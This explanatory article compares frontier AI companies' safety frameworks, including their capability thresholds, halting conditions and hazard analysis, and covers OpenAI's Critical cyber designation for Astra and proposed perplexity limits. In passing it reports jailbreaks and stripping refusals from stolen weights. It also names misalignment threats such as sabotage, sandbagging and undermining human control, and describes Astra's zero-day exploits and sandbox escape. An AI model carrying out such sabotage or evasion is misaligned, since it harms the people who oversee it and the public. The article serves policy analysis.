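# Frontier AI company safety frameworks: capability thresholds, mitigations, emergency procedures and the missing hazard analysis

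## What a frontier safety framework is and what engineers mean by a hazard

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. "Frontier" models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, the protections it adds once a model has one of them, and the circumstances in which it would hold a model back. About a dozen companies have published such a policy since September 2023. The policies were voluntary at first, but California law now requires large developers to publish one.

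### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if Y is not ready. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm.

In the primer's worked example, the "if" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person in conversation well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.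 A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep such a model, which probably means pausing development once tests suggest that the ability is close.

Access controls alone would not be enough. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to comply anyway. Even if developers prevented jailbreaks, anyone with the model's weights could undo the refusal training.

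It is hard to tell whether the "if" has come true. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined people with no relevant expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, to learn which steps people most need help with. In 2024 most developers instead ran cheaper tests on simpler tasks, such as answering questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these would probably be a poor weapons adviser, but one that does well isn't necessarily a good one. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by applying the "then" when tests suggest that a model is close to having the ability, before anyone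 has shown that it does.

The idea appealed partly because people could accept it even if they disagreed about when dangerous models would arrive. Someone who expected them soon could expect protections soon, while someone who thought they would never arrive could expect companies to do little more than testing. The Carnegie Endowment also saw a planning benefit, since a company that forecasts when a capability will arrive knows when its security team has to be ready.

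### From one company to twelve

The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, first suggested policies of this kind, according to Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit*. Its evaluations team later became METR, an independent nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. By METR's definition, quoted in AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until those protections improve.

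Anthropic's policy, the first from a major AI company, took effect on 19 September 2023. It addressed "catastrophic risks", which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, with stricter requirements at each higher level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic explained that it tied protections to capabilities because AI differs from most industries. Nobody expects a new car model to have a rocket booster without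 warning, it said, but a new AI model may well have a dangerous ability that the last one lacked.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its framework, which scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. At first it left the mitigations for each level to be decided case by case, as the Carnegie Endowment noted.

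The idea spread beyond these companies through the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which is not legally binding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company had decided on them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and set out what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk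 below the threshold.

The signatories must therefore explain their thresholds to the public. The text mentions identifying risks several times, but it does not require companies to explain how they found the risks they set thresholds for.

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), which made twenty signatories. Twelve of them had a framework by December 2025, according to the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counted neither among the twelve.

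The number of companies with frameworks has changed less than the frameworks themselves, so any statement about their contents needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, from version 1.0 to version 3.4, five of them from 2026.

### What the policies contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) breaks the twelve policies into nine elements and records which companies have each one.

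| Element | What the company sets out | Policies, of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security of model weights | Measures against theft of or unauthorised access to the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a model's dangerous abilities | 12 | None |
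| Conditions for halting deployment | When it would hold back a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | When it would stop work on a model | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation | Testing that tries to bring out everything a model can do | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
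| Accountability | Who oversees compliance, inside or outside the company | 12 | None |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 | None |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still quoted the figures for thresholds and halting in July 2026, but one entry behind them is out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to pause, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains. Anthropic argued that a company that slows down alone merely falls behind less careful rivals. If no other company has changed its position, removing Anthropic from both halting counts would leave eight policies with conditions for halting deployment and seven with conditions for halting development.

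The counts also combine firm and loose wording. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. METR credits xAI with a condition for halting deployment because xAI requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test before it can be released. The Google DeepMind passage that METR quotes under halting development only gives examples of when the company would consider the risk acceptable.

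The frameworks do much worse on quality than METR's tallies might suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and found that a company adopting every leading practice already used by its peers would score only 54%. That is triple the median score, which implies a median of about 18%. The paper attributes the low scores to vague commitments that leave outsiders unable to predict what a company will decide or to check afterwards whether it did what it promised.

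### Loss, hazard, threat model and risk

Engineers who work on dangerous systems distinguish between several ideas that people ordinarily call "danger" or "risk". A petrol depot is a useful example.

A *loss* is an outcome that people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable. At the depot, a loss would be workers or neighbours dying, or the site burning down.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that, in bad enough surroundings, leads to a loss. For example, petrol vapour outside a depot's tanks is a hazard. Wind may disperse it unnoticed, but if the air is still and an engine is running by the fence, it ignites. The depot's manager has some control over whether petrol leaves the tank, but cannot control the weather or every passing vehicle, which is the practical reason for defining a hazard as a state of the system. STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding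 hazards, uses this definition. Other safety standards use "hazard" more loosely for any potential source of harm.

A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, and by what route. For example, vapour could end up outside the tanks because a level gauge sticks, the operator trusts it, and the pump runs until the tank overflows. A thief drilling into a pipe could cause the same result by a very different route.

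*Risk* combines how likely a loss is with how severe it would be. Suppose a tank overflows once every 50 years, one overflow in ten ignites, and each fire kills five people on average. The expected number of deaths is 1/50 × 1/10 × 5, or 0.01 a year. An independent cut-off switch that stops nine overflows in ten would reduce that to 0.001.

The same terms can be applied to an AI model, with some care. Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk, which includes thousands of deaths, describes losses. If the loss is a mass poisoning or a deliberate epidemic, the corresponding hazard is that a model able to coach a novice through making the weapon is running where a novice can get that coaching. The surroundings are bad if they include someone who wants to do this and can obtain the materials. In one threat model, a small group with some laboratory training jailbreaks a public chatbot. In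 another, thieves copy the weights and remove the model's refusals. The risk depends on how many groups would try, how much more often they would succeed with the model's help, and how many people would die. Nobody knows any of these numbers well.

A capability is therefore one ingredient of a hazard. The same model has the same ability on an isolated computer that no outsider can query, but there it is like the depot's petrol when it is safely inside the tank. Some hazards also arise without unusual knowledge or anyone intending harm. For example, an AI agent may hold passwords that its task does not require while nobody monitors how it uses them. That system state could lead to a loss, and a test of the model's biology knowledge would not reveal it.

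The frameworks use terms more loosely than this. METR defines threat models as plausible pathways to catastrophic harm, which is close to the engineers' meaning, but then lists "cyberoffense" as one. Cyberoffense is a *risk domain*, a class of danger that contains many pathways.

### Where thresholds and mitigations sit

Under ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, an organisation first *identifies* risks by finding, recognising and describing them. It then *analyses* how likely each one is and what the consequences would be. Next it *evaluates* the results against its criteria for what it will accept. Finally it *treats* the risks that don't meet those criteria, by removing the cause, adding protection or giving up the activity. It monitors and consults throughout. At the depot, someone would write down "vapour outside the tanks", estimate how often that happens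 and what follows, compare the answer with the harm the company will tolerate, and fit the cut-off switch.

Most of what the companies publish belongs to the later stages. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is only part of analysis, because it measures what the model can do but not who would use it or to what effect. The threshold is the criterion for evaluation. Mitigations and halting are both treatment. The main departure from standard practice is that most companies state the criterion as an ability, whereas ISO 31000 would suggest a level of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that capability thresholds measure risk less directly than risk thresholds do, but defends them as easier to measure. That seems a fair trade-off as long as the ability is what drives the risk.

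Hazard identification comes before all of this, and a mistake in it affects every later stage. An if-then commitment can only take effect for a condition that somebody has written down. If a company never thought of a danger, it will have no test or threshold for it, and any mitigation would help only by luck.

The companies do describe some work of this kind. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. OpenAI maintains a threat model for each category it tracks, and its internal Safety Advisory Group approves each threat model. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which introduced version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic said it was drawing on risk management practices from other high-consequence industries.

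The resulting lists still differ. In METR's comparison, Meta covered two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI covered three and Google DeepMind five, including harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions). When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it added "high-stakes sabotage" by a model and removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals in the new policy and suggested that Anthropic may now consider those risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues describe the companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification.

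Companies build different models and may reasonably worry about different things, so their lists can differ without any of them being wrong. But without knowing how a company made its list, an outsider who notices that a danger is missing cannot tell whether the company examined it and set it aside or never considered it.

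## Capability thresholds: what the companies say would trigger action

A capability threshold is the "if" in an if-then commitment, so its wording determines which dangers the company will respond to and how early. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds quite differently, even for the dangers they all track.

### The current wordings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. The Google DeepMind thresholds given here come from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, and the company may have revised them since.

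In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to Astra, a model that had come close to the framework's top cyber level. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December 2026.

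The 2025 text has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could create new ones. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, argued that the first version's Low and Medium levels had been useful for thinking about how dangerous different models were, even though they never delayed a release.

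| Danger | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Novel weapons: stands in for the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention. | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
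| Cyberattack | No threshold. | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: develops exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
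| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation. | High: is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: can do fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. | Speeds up AI progress substantially over historical rates, or fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. |
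| Misalignment | Has extensive access, is highly relied on, and could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. | No separate threshold. | Is aware and stealthy enough that, without further mitigations, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. |

The two empty cells could mislead. Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyber operations as a capability under investigation but had not yet set a threshold. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026, and version 3.4 has not restored it. Anthropic says that its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that other work, such as its Usage Policy, addresses the rest. But its framework does not specify any level of hacking ability that would require the company to act.

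OpenAI deals with misalignment indirectly. It lists related abilities, such as deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, as research topics but sets no thresholds for them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 text, observes that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model with a strong tendency to deceive its developers but poor hacking skills would therefore not trigger them.

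The other large American developers differ more in method than in subject. In their 2025 texts:

- Meta began with catastrophic outcomes and asked whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to one.
- xAI set limits on test results. Besides the limit on restricted biology and chemistry answers, it required a model to lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test called MASK.
- Microsoft graded models from low to critical risk on weapons, cyber operations and autonomy.
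- Amazon set a single critical threshold for each of weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research.

### Describing an ability or describing a harm

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by the harm that a model's help would add. A model can therefore cross one company's threshold without crossing the other's.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind could run the same tests on a model, get the same results and still classify it differently. For example, a model might be able to find exploitable flaws in ordinary business software and write working attacks for them without human guidance. OpenAI's High level covers a model that automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally useful flaws, so a convincing demonstration would be enough to cross it. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, someone must also judge what would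 happen in the world. If criminals can already rent tools that are nearly as good, and the likely victims can restore their systems from backups within a day, the model might make small attacks cheaper without adding expected harm on a severe scale. In that case, it would fall below Google DeepMind's threshold.

An ability is easier to measure than a harm, as the Frontier Model Forum pointed out, but it may turn out not to matter much. A threshold based on added harm depends on guesses about attackers and defenders, which leaves a company under commercial pressure a lot of room to decide that nothing has changed. (Calculating expected harm explicitly would narrow that room, if anyone had the numbers.)

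Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Only the last of these conditions is a capability, so Anthropic could cross the threshold without training a better model, by giving an existing one more access. This is why Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold". This threshold is the closest in the table to an engineer's description of a hazard, because it describes the state of a whole system.

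### How a company decides that a model has crossed

These definitions do not specify which test results would count as crossing a threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet give very specific details in advance about which evaluations will decide this. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It said fixed tests could miss emerging risks or be triggered well before a model had the capability that mattered.

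Anthropic has also made its safety margin less precise. Under its first policy, tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) short of the danger. Anthropic found that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish such a margin, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. It now asks for informal estimates of how further scaling and research will affect a model's performance. Google DeepMind keeps a margin by setting alert levels on its early-warning tests that a model should reach before it reaches the threshold.

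That leaves much to judgement. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the chief executive then make the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

Both companies have handled uncertainty with a "cannot rule out" rule. A company adds protections when it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, without waiting for proof that the model is above it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. The argument for the rule is that wrongly leaving protections off, which may lead to deaths, is a worse mistake than adding them unnecessarily, which loses the company some time and annoys some customers.

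A weakness of the rule is that a company's ability to rule out a capability depends on how good its tests are. As models improve and get top marks on the existing tests, the company can rule out less, whatever the models can really do. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult, and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, having promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This seems sensible for a threshold that nobody can measure well, because the company writes the report whether or not it decides that the model has crossed it.

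### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest public example of the rule in use. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High. While still assessing Astra, OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet them.

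A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human intervention, it can find "zero-day" flaws (those unknown to the software's maintainers) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

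On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The post describes several pieces of evidence, some more relevant to the threshold than others.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws, so the test is too easy to measure the model's limit. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the test's material in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a second version from 20 high-severity flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this version, Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing much less text.

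These benchmarks cover known flaws, whereas the first Critical condition concerns unknown ones. More relevant to that condition, Astra incidentally found two zero-day flaws during the second benchmark and used them in one of its attacks. OpenAI then turned to expert-led assessments. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the sandbox, which is supposed to isolate web content from the rest of the machine. In a hardened operating system, Astra chained several flaws to go from an unprivileged account to full control.

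This is strong evidence that Astra can do the kind of thing the threshold describes. The evidence that it can do so for "many" systems is weaker, because the post gives detailed results only for a browser, a browser engine and an operating system, and doesn't say how many others OpenAI tried. The post also doesn't explain how much the experts contributed during the assessments they led, which matters because the threshold specifies "without human intervention". OpenAI concluded from the overall evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold. That conclusion is reasonable, and it would have been unwise to wait until Astra had broken a dozen more systems. But it is a judgement, and another company could have stayed at "cannot rule out" on the same results.

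OpenAI made the designation less than four weeks after the first notice. If it had waited for the designation before acting, Astra would have spent most of August under controls meant for a less capable model. OpenAI released Astra only after adding protections against misuse and unauthorised actions.

### Crossing by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways, the second of which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic defines this as making progress in one year that would otherwise have taken two. Its example starts with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if that much improvement happens in a single year.

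Three further conditions apply. The doubling must hold against both the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research and the fastest sustained pace it recorded before AI was contributing much. Automation, rather than more staff or computers, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

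In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, an independent evaluator, then examined an unredacted version of the risk report and other private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

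A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so Anthropic's statement was correct. But nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%, and whether the threshold was crossed depends on the standard of proof. If a crossing had to be more likely than not, the answer would have been no. Under the rule that OpenAI applied to Astra, a crossing that METR considered plausible would have been enough to act on.

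Anthropic changed its position within days. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said in an updated filing that it might soon reach the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. According to Zinner, Anthropic said in a further filing the next day that it had now determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

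The two statements are compatible, because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Including expectations makes sense because a benchmark result reflects research that has already happened, so a company that waits for the trend to appear will act late. But it gives outsiders less to check. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Astra's designation at least came with a description of what the model had done.

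### Compared with what?

Most of the thresholds involve *uplift*, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with the other means available. If a company counts earlier AI models among those means, each new model may seem to add little uplift even though the total increase across models is large.

Suppose, for example, that a group of amateurs has a 1% chance of making a biological weapon without AI. Each new model raises that chance by one percentage point, and the company acts only if a model raises it by at least three points over the previous model. After eight models the group's chance is 9%, but no model has triggered the threshold. If the company had compared every model with the original 1%, the third would have triggered it.

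One solution is to fix the baseline in time, which the companies have partly done. OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons uses a baseline of the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Its threshold for known weapons has no date and requires only that the model "significantly help". For AI research, Anthropic's baseline is a period without significant AI contributions. That baseline is fixed in principle, but it gets harder to establish as the period recedes.

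Uplift is hard to measure against a fixed 2021 baseline because the control group must work without AI, and many potential participants now use it every day. The baseline also becomes less useful for deciding what to do next. Once several freely available models far exceed the 2021 tools, a company learns little from finding that its new model does too.

The best argument for considering *marginal risk*, the risk that one company's model adds to what other models already pose, is that withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can download an equally capable one. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to whole companies when it dropped its commitment to pause. But every developer can reason this way at once, and together they may impose a risk that none of them would have accepted alone.

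Anthropic allows the marginal-risk argument but sets extra requirements for using it. In the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, it must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain how its models and mitigations compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

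These rules make creep easier to notice but do not set a level at which it has to stop. Even with a dated baseline, which keeps the threshold from drifting, a company can cross the threshold and proceed on the ground that everyone else has crossed it too.

### Help for whom?

A model may help a chemistry student a great deal but a weapons scientist not at all. A statement about uplift is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is being helped, and the thresholds often leave this out.

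The weapons thresholds are the most specific about who would be using the model. Anthropic describes the users in its first threshold as people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it assumes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. Evaluators can use these descriptions to decide whom to recruit for a trial. OpenAI's High level specifies novices with a basic relevant background. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to actors with low to medium resources, which is vaguer but still usable.

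The cyber thresholds are less well defined. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's specifies an attacker, so two evaluators could assume different ones and reach opposite answers in good faith. OpenAI's High level, for example, is about removing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, but those bottlenecks depend on the attacker. A petty criminal may lack the skill to write an exploit, while a national intelligence agency has plenty of people who can write one and may lack only the time to do it for a thousand targets.

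A fair defence of OpenAI's wording for its Critical level is that the user matters less as models do more of the work. That level concerns a model that can succeed without human intervention or with only a general goal, and almost anyone can supply a goal. In OpenAI's account of Astra, the company also had to guard against the model taking harmful actions of its own accord, with no malicious user involved. The defence does not apply to the High level, where a person still does part of the job and how much the model helps depends on who that person is.

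A company could also leave the user unspecified on purpose, since a threshold written for novices might overlook an expert who gains more. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds handle this better because they cover both kinds of user and specify what each is assumed to have.

### A shared threshold measured by perplexity

Each company has its own wording, tests and standard of proof, so readers can infer little about the others when one company's model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, called for shared standards with successive capability thresholds. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wrote that the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. It suggested *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations, as the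 most promising basis for the thresholds.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually came next, its perplexity over N tokens is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Suppose a model gave the two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. The average of −ln pᵢ is about 1.04, and its exponential, the perplexity, is about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports its results as log-perplexity, which is the average before taking the exponential.

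Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case a week earlier in an OpenAI essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It gives log-perplexities on OpenAI's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (perplexities of about 2.69 and 2.48, if the logarithms are natural). Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone.

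The essay acknowledges four problems with perplexity. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, and near that floor a small improvement may mean a large jump in ability. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

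The last problem is the most serious for a threshold. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit set slightly better than GPT-4's score would have let most of that progress through unchecked. He still considers the measure useful, as long as nobody treats it as complete.

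Outsiders also cannot check the published scores, because they come from OpenAI's private code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported. InfoCom adds that the proposal of 30 November leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed a similar complaint from Reuters that Pachocki's essay does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The proposal cannot work as a threshold until someone settles these points.

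The thresholds in the table cover only dangers that a company has already thought of. Pachocki writes that he does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. A limit on general ability has the advantage that it could stop a developer before its models gained such abilities, but the developer would still need a way to work out what to test for before continuing.

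## From capability to expected harm: setting a threshold by risk

A capability threshold specifies what a model must be able to do before the company acts, but not how much harm the company will accept. Two thresholds in the same framework could therefore allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Some researchers want companies to start by setting a *risk threshold*, the highest level of expected harm they would accept, combining likelihood and severity, and then work out which capabilities could push the risk above it.

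### What a risk threshold is for

Regulators in other industries already set such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a more modest role for risk thresholds. A company would first set a limit on acceptable risk. It would then build risk models, which trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and use them to find the capability level at which estimated risk would exceed that limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would mainly rely on it when deciding whether to develop or release a model.

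Risk thresholds would therefore inform capability thresholds without replacing them. They wouldn't determine capability thresholds automatically, because a company might have good reasons to distrust a particular risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues recommended this limited role because estimates of AI risk are far less reliable than tests of capability.

They still gave several arguments for setting risk thresholds. The main one was that a risk threshold deals directly with harm to society, whereas a capability threshold may focus on an ability that turns out to be harmless. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company compare cyber risks with biological ones and divide its safety effort accordingly. Fixing the limit in advance would also make it harder for a company to see a result and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

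Choosing the limit is difficult even where regulators have decades of experience. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues argued that regulators, rather than companies, ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the limit.

### The calculation

Anterola and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. They divide misuse into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and calculate for each one:

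expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the difference between two versions of this calculation, summed over all pathways:

added harm = Σ (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

They then multiply the result by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, an interface through which any customer can use the model, and lower if the company restricts access. It can exceed 1 if the company publishes the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its protections.

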